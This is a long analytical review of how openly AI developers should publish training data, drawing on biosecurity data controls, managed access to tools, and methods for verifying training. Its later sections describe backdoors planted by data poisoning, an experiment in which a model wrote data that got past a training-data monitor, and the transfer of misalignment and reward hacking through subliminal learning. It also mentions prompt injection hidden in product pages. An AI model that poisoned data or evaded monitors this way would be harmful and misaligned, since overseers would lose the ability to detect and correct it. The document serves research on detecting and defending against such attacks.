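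Hospitals and health services already run such secure environments. England's OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse patient records without seeing them, and Pannu says it covers 95% of the UK population. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing examples don't include large-scale AI training, which might require special computing clusters or a deal with a big cloud company. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside the secure environment, because releasing its weights would undo much of the protection.

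When the interviewer suggested to Pannu that 99% of the data would stay at BDL-0, she called that "a pretty good guess", adding that nobody keeps a comprehensive record of these datasets. She thinks the top two levels would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer, many of which probably limit access already. If she is right, the restrictions are a small exception to openness. But Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough.

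The evidence also does not fully match the levels, because the experiments in which developers left out virus data mostly concern ordinary sequences, which belong in BDL-1, while the strictest controls apply to functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data matters most because cells and organisms are too complicated for a model to predict a virus's behaviour from its genes alone. That is plausible, but they mention several models that predict viral fitness using only sequences, and they say the levels would need revision if sequences turn out to be enough.

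Such a revision might come too late, because much sequence data is already public. War on the Rocks lists GenBank and the Sequence Read Archive among the American databases that the whole world uses, and the smallpox genome has been online for years. The proposal covers only newly created data, so it wouldn't restrict any of this, but it could still be useful because the dangerous part may be measurements that nobody has made yet. The US government is helping to produce more biological data for AI. In October 2026 NIH, the country's medical research agency, joined an effort to build data and other resources for models that predict how cells respond to disease (NIH, 2026).

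### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules specifying which virus families, measurements and quantities of data belong at each level. A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification within a guaranteed time, and the Board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment. Scientists who disagreed could appeal to a separate, independent body.

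The rules would apply to privately funded research too. Many American biosafety rules apply only to institutions that take federal money, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in a newer rule on DNA orders. Scientists abroad are harder to cover, because a dataset published in one country is available in all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts a similar one. Pannu (2025) asked the US Congress to have the White House science office draft a framework for biological data controls.

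Scientists have good reason to worry about delay. At NIH, committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, and applicants have complained that some decisions look arbitrary and are nearly impossible to appeal. Vague rules make these problems worse. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn something. They expect the Board to replace this wording with objective criteria, which will be hard. When the US government issued new rules on risky pathogen research in 2026, even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would add to the confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw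 Mixed Reviews* (2026).

Clear criteria also show attackers what to look for. At the current proposal's level of detail, this probably helps them little, because governments already publish lists of dangerous agents and scientists have argued about the properties in the table for decades. But the Board's rules would have to name particular virus families and kinds of measurement, and rules precise enough for a busy scientist to apply are also more useful to someone with bad intentions. Since old data stays open, the rules could even lead that person to public datasets that would have been BDL-4 if they had been made later. The Board could publish the broad categories and give the finer thresholds only to laboratories that need them, but this would reduce the transparency that makes an appeal worth having.

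Outbreaks are the hardest test of the proposal, which would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, considers what this would have meant in January 2020. A genome of the new virus became public on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates. Some of this early research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. A panel would have had to decide whether to lift the controls before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

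The post supports the proposal but argues for an exception that doesn't require a committee decision. One option is to lift the controls automatically when health authorities report a new human virus, and let the panel restore them later. This would have protected the vaccine work in 2020. However, anything published in the first few weeks would stay public, including data on a virus that turned out to be dangerous and easy to modify.

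### Controlling the tools as well

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) restricts trained models, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues restrict data. Carter and Butchello wrote the framework for NTI after interviewing developers, funders and other experts. It has four risk levels. Level 1 includes a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact, which anyone may download. Level 2 includes a broad model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has tested in the laboratory. Level 3 includes a model that redesigns a harmless gene-therapy virus so that it gets past existing immunity. Level 4 includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments.

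For a level 2 download, users would confirm an email address or phone number and show that they belong to a relevant institution or group. At level 3, the developer might also call them, look at government identification or check their publications. Level 4 adds checks on the project, such as reviewing grant documents or talking to a colleague. If users can reach the model only through an online service, the requirements drop by one level, because the developer can monitor their use and cut them off.

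Many users are better off with the online service than a download, because they don't need their own hardware or much technical skill. There is no equally good way to provide access to data. A secure environment protects the data, but it takes more work to use than a website, and researchers can't simply read through the records and notice something odd.

The two proposals also depend on each other. Carter and Butchello note that anyone with enough skill and computing power can use a model's published code and training data to build one of equal performance. Restricting a level 4 model therefore achieves very little if the developer publishes everything that went into it, unless the training is too expensive for outsiders to repeat. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good controls on data would make it safer to publish models openly, because people couldn't easily get the material to retrain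 them for harm. The developer of a fully open model can't rely on either safeguard without leaving the dangerous data out from the start.

The checks on users raise the same problem as approval committees for AI researchers. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that tests of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over new groups and scientists in poorer countries. More flexible checks would help, but they require people to read the applications.

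Academic promotion is another obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic, says it took years to persuade promotion committees to value open-source software. Most committees still wouldn't give much credit for a model with restricted access, and the laboratory would have to pay to host it for years. Public funding could solve the hosting problem more easily than the promotion problem.

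Controls could also help some researchers. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access partly because American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems, which makes even existing data hard to use. A shared secure platform could give approved scientists more data than they have now, but everyone else would lose access. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that when a model learns from inaccessible data, outsiders can't easily judge what it may be capable of. Independent safety evaluators should therefore be among the first to get access to data at the highest levels of control.

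### What a rule for RL environments might look like

Neither scheme was designed for RL environments, but the reasoning behind the data levels applies to them fairly well. Functional data is dangerous because a model can learn from it which changes to a virus "work". Similarly, a model in an RL environment learns from the verifier which attempts succeed. A rule could therefore grade an environment by the ability its verifier rewards.

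School maths, polite conversation and the calendar bug from the worked example would be at level 0. Finding planted flaws in small practice programs might be at level 1 or 2, since students do this in ordinary security courses. An environment that rewards working attacks on software in current use would be higher, and one that scores designs for dangerous pathogens against laboratory results would be at the top. The grade would have to depend on the whole environment, because a harmless-looking task description can come with a dangerous verifier, and the same container can support both tasks to repair a flaw and tasks to exploit it.

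For the middle levels, a developer could publish the task texts and keep the verifier on a server that accepts attempts and returns scores. A daily limit would make the server more useful for checking than for training. With a limit of 1,000 attempts per user per day, for example, an auditor could learn a lot about the verifier's mistakes in a week. Xiaomi's thirty-step run for MiMo-V2.6 used 30 × 25,088 = 752,640 attempts, which would take just over two years to score under that limit.

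The limit wouldn't stop everyone, because smaller training runs need fewer attempts, a determined group could open many accounts, and a user could collect enough scores to train an imitation of the verifier. Auditors would miss some faults if they could only submit attempts, so approved auditors would need to read the verifier's code in a secure environment.

The case for withholding environments is weaker than the case for withholding virus data. Measuring how a virus behaves takes a laboratory, but a competent programmer needs only a computer to write a hacking environment and test whether an attack worked. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, withholding the environment achieves less because many attackers could have made it without help. A restriction would do the most good where the verifier depends on something scarce, such as unpublished experiments or unpatched flaws in real software. For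 software flaws, the restriction could end once the patch was released, as in ordinary computer security.

### Pace: keeping the race from getting too close

Withholding environments according to their hazard level would not affect most of NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, because tasks in maths, coding and tool use aren't especially dangerous. But the pace argument is about these environments, because they make models more capable in general.

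Bostrom set out the argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2017, when the leading companies still regularly presented their latest work at conferences. He thought that a developer who published more would probably speed up the field a little, and that this would be good for most people in the short term. He was more concerned about the period just before someone builds an AI far more capable than humans. If all developers have the same algorithms then, the leader's advantage comes only from computing power and data, and more groups end up close behind.

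In Bostrom's example, making such a system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A developer can do that work and still be first if it leads by a year, but not if it leads by a month. In a race that close, if there are enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards. Similarly, if a safety measure makes the system slower, the leader can accept that for a while with a comfortable lead, but may not be able to in a close race.

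Bostrom mostly used "openness" to mean sharing code and ideas, and he counted data among the things that would still separate developers. A fully open release also shares the data, so his argument applies to it more strongly, if the data is good enough for leading developers to want. Olmo's data mostly isn't good enough, if Lambert is right that fully open recipes are far behind. Xiaomi's account of how it scaled up reinforcement learning may be more useful to competitors, although the best closed models are still ahead of Xiaomi's.

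One step in Bostrom's reasoning applies less well to training data. He expected safety research to be fairly open anyway, so more openness would mostly speed up other work. But most companies keep their training data secret, so publishing it would speed up safety research too. Bostrom favoured openness about safety measures and wanted outsiders to be able to help with a project's safety work. But it is hard to publish data and environments that help people find faults without also helping people build models.

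Bostrom also saw that openness makes it less likely that a small group will take all the benefits of advanced AI for itself. People who worry about AI safety disagree about how much this should count. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described this disagreement soon after Bostrom's paper first circulated and noted that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrated power. Biosecurity researchers don't necessarily want AI to slow down. Pannu, for example, wants to "step on the gas" for clearly beneficial work, such as models of whole cells and better clinical trials.

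Managed access does little for someone worried that release speeds up AI development, because a rival AI company is a legitimate user by almost any test and would pass the identity check. Delaying publication might work better. If a developer published its data and environments a year after the model, outsiders could still look for the causes of the model's faults, and competitors would get year-old methods. However, outsiders would also be studying year-old faults, in a model people might already have stopped using.

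Bostrom points out that companies invest less in research if they can't profit from keeping the results to themselves. A law that forced every company to publish could therefore slow the field, even though one company's voluntary release would probably speed it up. He couldn't say which effect would be larger. The concern about speeding up the field is therefore a better argument against a particular release than against a disclosure law.

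### Safety or commercial secrecy?

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep data and methods secret, because competitors would use them. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it declined to disclose GPT-4's training data, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each reason mattered. The argument that release would speed up AI development is particularly easy to misuse, because information that would help other developers is also information a company would want to protect as a trade secret.

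Access conditions can be a clue to why a company withholds something. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model of protein structure, through an online service, but people who want to download the weights must show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. That rule keeps out competing drug companies at least as effectively as it keeps out attackers. Carter and Butchello report that companies often consider misuse in such decisions, so the motives may be mixed.

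Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body to classify pathogen data because they don't trust scientists, or the agencies that fund them, to judge their own risks. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, which may also overstate the danger when secrecy is profitable. To claim a hazard credibly, a company would have to identify the kind of material and the ability it might give someone, let an independent reviewer see the material, and release the rest of the data. A developer could meet that standard fairly easily if it withheld a few thousand virology papers from a corpus of trillions of tokens, but it would need a different justification for withholding the whole corpus.

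## The case that publication alone does not make a model trustworthy

When a developer publishes a large model's weights, dataset and training code, nobody outside the company can confirm that the code and dataset produced those weights. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue that users of a fully open model still have to trust its developer to a degree that users of good open-source software don't. They question the assumption, shared by people who want developers to publish everything and people who want some of it withheld, that anyone who sees the published data knows what the model learned from. All four researchers work at ETH Zurich, which co-leads the fully open Apertus project, and they don't claim that closed models are safer.

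### How a model differs from open-source software

Zingg and colleagues think the comparison between open models and open-source software fails for four reasons. Supporters of open models often make this comparison, and the "many eyes" principle holds that enough independent reviewers will find every bug in open-source software.

One reason publication isn't enough is that outsiders can't verify a large model by rebuilding it. A programmer who distrusts a downloaded program can compile the published source code and compare the result with the download, bit by bit. This check is easy, and a mismatch is a good reason to suspect tampering. But repeating the training of a large model costs millions of dollars, and the weights will differ even if nobody has tampered with anything.

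Models are also harder to patch than most software, where a patch usually changes only a few lines. A developer who finds a dangerous behaviour in a model can try to remove it with a little fine-tuning, but this is unreliable and sometimes only makes the behaviour harder to detect. Retraining from scratch is more dependable but far too expensive to do after every discovery. Developers also have no standard way to send the corrected model to people who downloaded the old one, and a correction may not work on a copy that someone has since altered.

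A company that runs a vulnerable web server usually suffers when someone attacks it, so it has a reason to install the patch. But when someone uses a flaw in a model to get help with a weapon, the victims are other people. The person misusing the model will keep the old version, so updates by honest users don't prevent the harm.

Finally, nobody can read a model the way a programmer reads code. The weights are numbers with no clear link to what the model does. The training data is text, but there is too much of it for a person to read. Olmo 3's pretraining mix holds about 6 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.5 trillion words, which would take someone more than 30,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Software can process it all, but neither a person nor a program can look at a document and predict what a model will learn from it in combination with all the others.

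The comparison slightly overstates how much openness helps software. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, sat in public code for about two years before anyone reported it, and Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. Two of the four reasons also have little to do with data. Once the weights are public, patching is hard and victims can't protect themselves, and releasing the dataset too makes neither problem much worse. Whether publishing data earns trust depends mostly on the other two reasons, which concern repeating the training and reading the data.

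### Who gains from openness, attacker by attacker

Zingg and colleagues consider four kinds of attacker, and openness helps against some of them much more than others.

The most familiar attacker targets a finished model through its inputs. A user might trick it into giving dangerous instructions, or a shop might hide text on a product page so that AI shopping agents buy the expensive version. Openness probably helps this attacker more than it helps defenders. Most of the advantage comes from the weights, which let people test attacks privately and strip out safeguards. Published data also helps by showing where safety training is thin, for instance in languages with few examples. Researchers use the same access to find weaknesses, and much of what people know about protecting closed models came from experiments on open-weight ones. But attackers have the advantage when a weakness takes a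 day to find and months to repair. Nobody has yet measured how much of the extra risk comes from the data and how much from the weights, and Zingg and colleagues call for that research.

An outsider can also try to corrupt the model itself. One way is to upload a doctored copy under the original name. Openness helps here, because the developer can publish a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) for users to check their downloads against. The other way is *data poisoning*, planting text on websites in the hope that a developer will collect it. Defenders can search a published dataset for planted text, but an attacker who has read the published filtering code knows which checks the text has to pass. A dataset published as a list of web addresses is even more vulnerable, because whoever controls a page can change it after the developer has checked it.

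Against a dishonest employee, I would expect openness to help defenders most, were it not for the size of the data.

An employee might tamper with ordinary code. For example, changing only the order of the training examples can bias a model, and outside programmers can spot this if the data-loading code is public. But if the employee slips a few bad examples into a large preference dataset, outsiders may be no more likely to notice than colleagues were.

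The last attacker is the developer. Suppose a company wants its coding agent to send customers' private files to headquarters. If customers run the published weights on their own machines, the company can't quietly swap in a different model later, as it could with an online service. It also has to hide the training examples that taught the model to steal files, either by publishing them in disguised form or by leaving them out and lying about it. With software, a suspicious customer could expose that lie by compiling the source code.

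### Why an honest repeat gives different weights

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation. In double precision, a common 64-bit format, the representable numbers just above 10^16 are two apart, so 10^16 + 1 rounds back down to 10^16. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

Both lines contain the same three numbers. Training often uses shorter formats that round much more coarsely. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for language models, 256 + 1 gives 256.

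A graphics chip (GPU) adds up a long list by splitting it among thousands of small processors and combining their subtotals. The order depends on the chip, so different chips can get different totals. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other reasons that results differ. Some hardware multiplies and adds in one operation and rounds once, while other hardware rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different makes of chip produce different "random" numbers from the same seed. Changing the number of machines usually changes the order of the training examples. Most training software has a "deterministic" setting, but it only guarantees the same result on the same machine.

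Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit spreads. Two faithful runs of the same recipe end with different weights, even if the models are about equally good. Cameron Wolfe's claim that outsiders can reproduce every Olmo 3 checkpoint exactly is therefore too strong, at least for anyone with different hardware. Someone who spent millions repeating the run and got slightly different weights couldn't tell whether Ai2 had left something out or the chips had rounded differently.

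Outsiders could decide to accept weights that match only approximately, but a dishonest developer may need only a small mismatch to hide tampering. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data they were trained on.

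### Proof-of-learning

Researchers have tried to close this gap in several ways. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the developer keep a record of the training run, with regular checkpoints and a list of the examples used between them. A verifier reruns a few of the stretches between checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the developer's own checkpoints. The verifier should also confirm that the record starts from random weights. Otherwise, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, a developer could train on a private dataset first and begin the record afterwards.

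Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model. Later researchers found what they called "systemic vulnerabilities", and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both robustness and scaling to large models as unsolved. The original standard was also designed for disputes over who owns a model. A thief wouldn't bother to forge a record if it took as much work as honest training, but a company hiding a backdoor might be willing to do the extra work.

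Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked more directly at the data. In their scheme, the developer commits to a random seed before training, which makes it harder to arrange the run to support a false account later. A model does unusually well for a while on text it has just seen, so if the next checkpoint shows no such improvement on the documents the developer listed, the model probably never saw them. The checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. They are good at exposing large lies about the data, but Donaghy and colleagues object that they give only probabilistic evidence and could miss the few examples needed for a backdoor.

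### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince someone that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. For training, the developer first publishes *commitments* to the dataset and the weights. A commitment is a short code that hides the contents but prevents the developer from changing them afterwards. The developer then produces a proof that running the stated training algorithm on the committed data gives the committed weights. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the developer or a chip maker.

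The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Early systems handled logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. *zkDL* (2023) handled a neural network with 10 million parameters, taking less than a second per training update. In a later system, Kaizen, each new proof also confirms the previous one, so the developer ends up with one proof for the whole run (*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, 2023). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for a small image-recognition network. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Language models are far larger and often train for more steps.

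Fine-tuning is easier to prove. In *zkLoRA*, Shi and Tao (2025) produced proofs of fine-tuning for models of up to 13 billion parameters, using a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their proof covers only the fine-tuning, so it would not reveal a backdoor from pretraining.

Liang and colleagues verify a finished model's test score instead of its training process. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses a test, and the developer proves what the model scored. Because the test is chosen after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to pass it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The method could be useful for a closed model, but it doesn't show which data produced the weights, and anyone with a fully open model can run the test themselves. Open models have nothing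 left to keep secret, so they need this technology only for proofs that take little computation to check.

### Repeating the training exactly

Another approach is to remove the randomness from the arithmetic, so that an auditor can repeat the training and check that the result is identical. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) estimated that their version was about 220 times more efficient than Kaizen on the same small image task. The auditor still needs enough computing power to train the model again.

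Open-1B, from the company Gensyn, is the largest language model so far to come with this kind of check. It has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn's software, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every type of chip, uses one rounding rule, and calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The order of the training text doesn't depend on how many machines are running. Gensyn published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can load a checkpoint, replay the next steps on a single computer, and see whether the hashes match exactly, with no margin of error that could hide cheating.

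The run took about 85,000 steps. Going by Gensyn's speed figures for a server with eight H100 chips, one chip would need about 15 minutes per step, or nearly two and a half years for the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many people to share the verification. The run has about 850 stretches between checkpoints, and each would take one chip about a day, so 850 volunteers with an H100 each could verify the entire run over a weekend.

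A few volunteers could still catch a developer who hid poisoned data carelessly. Suppose a developer secretly added 250 poisoned documents and spread them over 250 of the 850 stretches. An auditor who checked ten stretches at random would have about a 3% chance, (600/850)^10, of missing them all. If the developer packed all 250 into one stretch, ten checks would find it only about 1% of the time, so auditors would have to check nearly every stretch to be confident of catching it. It isn't clear, though, that a backdoor learned so quickly would survive the rest of training.

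Exact arithmetic is slow, and Donaghy and colleagues say training with it costs about five times as much as well-optimised ordinary training. If the same ratio held for Olmo 3's main reasoning model, its cost would rise from $2.75 million to nearly $14 million. Partly because of this expense, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as many tokens as Ai2 used for its similar-sized OLMo 2 model, and Open-1B does worse on benchmarks. The release also covers only pretraining. Post-training would be harder to repeat, especially reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts and may use outside software. The RepOps library is proprietary, so auditors who depend on it have to trust that the code does the arithmetic Gensyn says it does.

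### Trusting the chip maker instead

*Attested training* replaces most of the trust in the developer with trust in a hardware company. The developer trains the model inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to read or alter. The hardware produces a report containing a hash of the training code, and the code adds hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced. The hardware signs the report with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A user can then compare the report with the published files, which takes very little computing power.

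Until recently these protected areas existed mainly in ordinary processors, which are too slow for large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore keeps a small trusted core on the processor, sends the heavy calculations to unprotected GPUs, and redoes a random sample of them. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses NVIDIA's H100, which has its own protected mode. Large datasets sit on ordinary disks, where someone could alter them, so the system fingerprints each record as the training code reads it and combines the fingerprints into a total that is the same in any order. The overhead was below 11% for common operations, compared with Open-1B's fivefold increase.

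Zingg and colleagues report that attested training has so far worked only for fine-tuning and for small models. That may change soon. Large training runs depend on the connections between GPUs, and NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems also encrypt those connections, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

The remaining weakness is the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues trust Intel and NVIDIA to have built it correctly, and they exclude attacks by someone who tampers with it, for example by intercepting the signals between processor and memory. They also exclude side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing. These assumptions may be fine for a customer worried about a cloud company's rogue administrator, but a dishonest AI developer with its own data centre has the machines, engineers and time to attack the hardware.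 Attestation would be more convincing if the training took place in a building that somebody else controlled. Even then, a user who checked the training of NVIDIA's Nemotron models this way would be relying on the developer's own word, because NVIDIA also makes some of the hardware.

### How well inspection finds poisoned data

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly at full scale, it would show only that the published data produced the published weights, not that the data was clean. A developer who hid poisoned examples in the public dataset would pass every check.

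Zingg and colleagues conclude that publishing data and weights does not help much in finding poisoned models. Scanners have caught some backdoors, including by examining the weights, but they often fail when the bad behaviour has no trigger. In theory, someone can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect even with full access to the weights. A user can also, in theory, remove certain backdoors without finding them.

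In an experiment at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*) asked a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on real training data, but make a small research model misbehave. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker, who could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. But a developer who publishes its filtering code gives every attacker the same chance to practise. This is a good reason to keep some screening tools private, even if the data that passes them is public.

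Clarke and colleagues found a more fundamental problem with inspection. They made sets of poisoned examples that had little or no effect when a model trained on them alone, but planted a backdoor when mixed with harmless examples of a similar kind. In one demonstration, the backdoor was to answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. The model never did this after training on the poisoned set alone, but did it 72% of the time after training on the mixture. In a test closer to safety concerns, the share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under a particular instruction but hardly changed under a normal one.

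An auditor who tested the suspicious examples and the harmless ones separately would have cleared both. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on data built for the purpose, so nobody knows how often this happens in pretraining or by accident. The result makes document-by-document screening look less reliable, but it also supports publishing the full training mix. An auditor needs all of it, and a developer that releases only a sample or a few component datasets hasn't given outsiders enough to judge.

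Finding poisoned documents in published training data doesn't show who put them there. If 250 such documents turn up in a company's web data, the company can say that it collected them from the internet with the rest of that data, and this may well be true.

### Traits from models that nobody has published

Much of the data in a fully open release comes from other models, whose own training data may be secret. Zingg and colleagues cite Nemotron's post-training data for maths and coding as an example, since it consists largely of model-written answers. Apertus also uses model-written answers, which another model helps to score. A reader could inspect every answer without learning how the model that wrote it was trained.

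Training data can pass a trait from one model to another even when the trait isn't visible in the text. In what researchers call *subliminal learning*, a "teacher" model with some trait writes unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on that data picks up the trait. The Decoder reports that misalignment and reward hacking were also passed on this way, and that AI classifiers couldn't reliably detect the hidden signal.

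Clarke and colleagues note that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. A developer that trains a new model from scratch on another company's outputs should therefore mostly be safe from it, though the new model can still copy habits that are visible in the text. The risk is greater when a company trains several specialised versions of one model and then has a single student learn from all of them. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a fault in one teacher could then show up only in that teacher's subject, which a general safety test might not cover. Outsiders can't check the teachers behind MiMo-V2.6 for this kind of fault, because Xiaomi didn't release them with the model.

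One possible but untested defence is to remove the marks that show which model an example came from, such as a distinctive template, before mixing the data. A developer could still publish the sources in a separate file for auditors.

### What partial checks can still do

A supporter of publication can accept nearly all of this and reply that it asks too much, since companies worry about audits even though accountants don't examine every receipt. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this reply works, because a small chance of detection may not discourage anyone. The chance matters, but so does the size of the loss. A 5% chance of exposure is a serious threat to a company that would lose a hundred times what it gained by cheating, but it means little to one that expects to be out of business in a year.

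The existing checks also make lying harder. Hashes prevent a developer from quietly replacing the dataset after someone questions it. With checkpoints, a university group can repeat a short part of the run and see whether the model changes roughly as it should, and the test from Choi and colleagues can expose listed documents that the model never saw. A developer that trained on benchmark questions and deleted them from the published data would have to produce a false history consistent with all these checks, and could still be exposed if an employee talked or the model recited the missing questions. Hiding a few hundred documents would be much easier, so partial checks protect better against false claims about the general makeup of the data than against a carefully planted backdoor.

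Published files also stay available as detection tools improve. A developer that releases poisoned data today has to fool today's scanners and every one built while the model is still in use. Zingg and colleagues themselves say that a good new method for finding backdoors would make open data much more valuable.

They suggest one low-effort way to make cheating harder now. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of a large pool of data. It then uses a *randomness beacon*, a public service that issues unpredictable numbers at set times, to decide which documents the model will see and in what order. A dishonest developer can't ensure that a particular poisoned document gets in, so it has to plant more of them, which makes them easier to find. Users would still need some way to confirm that the developer trained on the chosen documents, but rerunning even part of the training would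 make that harder to fake.

Zingg and colleagues think that publishing the weights without the data could be the best choice for people who mainly want to run and adapt a model themselves, since the data does little to establish trust and can attract lawsuits. This is reasonable if trust in the developer is all that matters. But even an honest developer's data can contain a mistake, and outsiders may be able to trace it if the data is published.

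Secrecy does not solve the verification problem either. A regulator with private access to a closed model's weights, code and data has no better way to confirm that the code and data produced the weights than the public has with an open model. Zingg and colleagues warn that a government audit might partly cover material the developer never used, and that people would still trust its approval. Managed access needs verified training as much as publication does, and fewer people could notice if the files didn't match.

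## Whether published data lets outsiders find and correct faults

A developer can publish exactly the data it used and still have taught its model something by mistake. Outsiders have looked for such mistakes mainly in models from Ai2, because few other releases include enough data to try. They use *data attribution*, which means estimating which training examples caused a behaviour. The most reliable method would be to leave out one example at a time, retrain the model and see what changed, but a dataset of 260,000 examples would need 260,000 training runs. Researchers instead rank the examples using methods that need less computation. Some then remove the top-ranked examples and retrain once to check whether those examples caused the behaviour or only resemble it.

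### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what would happen if one training example had counted for slightly more. For a training example z and a test question q, the usual formula is:

change in error on q, per unit of extra weight on z ≈ −(gradient for q) · H⁻¹ · (gradient for z)

A gradient shows how fast the error on an example would grow as each of the model's weights increases. H, the Hessian, shows how the gradients of the whole training set change as the weights change. A negative result means that more of z in training would have lowered the model's error on q.

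Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which it uses as its prediction for each of the numbers 2, 4 and 9. If the error is half the squared distance, training settles on the mean, w = 5. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1. The 9 is a third of the data, so removing it should change w by about −4 ÷ 3 = −1.33, to 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3, so the estimated change is in the right direction but too small. With thousands of examples, the gap would almost disappear. In a language model, though, H has a row and a column for every weight. A model with 7 billion weights would need 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to use rough approximations.

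Even the approximations are too slow for a whole pretraining corpus. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty instead used a sample to study where Olmo 3 gets its ability to interpret people's feelings and intentions. They drew 5.68 million documents from about 1.26 billion, or less than 0.5%, spread over 576 categories, and estimated how much each category influenced the model's answers on four benchmarks. Literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads had an unusually strong influence on answers to the social-reasoning benchmark, SocialIQA. Technical documentation and science writing had more influence on answers to tests of factual knowledge, including knowledge of social science.

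Matlin and Chakraborty then had Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its SocialIQA score fell further than when they did the same with random documents from that category, though Ai2's account doesn't give the size of the drop. The comparison is a good one because the two groups of literature differed only in their ranking. Retraining would be stronger evidence, since unlearning can damage a model in ways that leaving a document out would not. The study connects an ability to kinds of writing, and tracing a particular fault to particular documents would need a much denser sample.

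### Looking up the model's words

Searching the training data for the model's exact words is much faster. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that does this while the user waits. For the 32B version of OLMo 2, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. The sorting lets a computer look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, without reading the whole corpus. The tool finds the longest passages in a response that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

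In one test, OLMo solved a problem from an American mathematics competition, and the tool found one of the steps, a calculation with the answer 210, in the post-training data. The match does not prove that the model had memorised the step, because many people could write the same line independently. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output.

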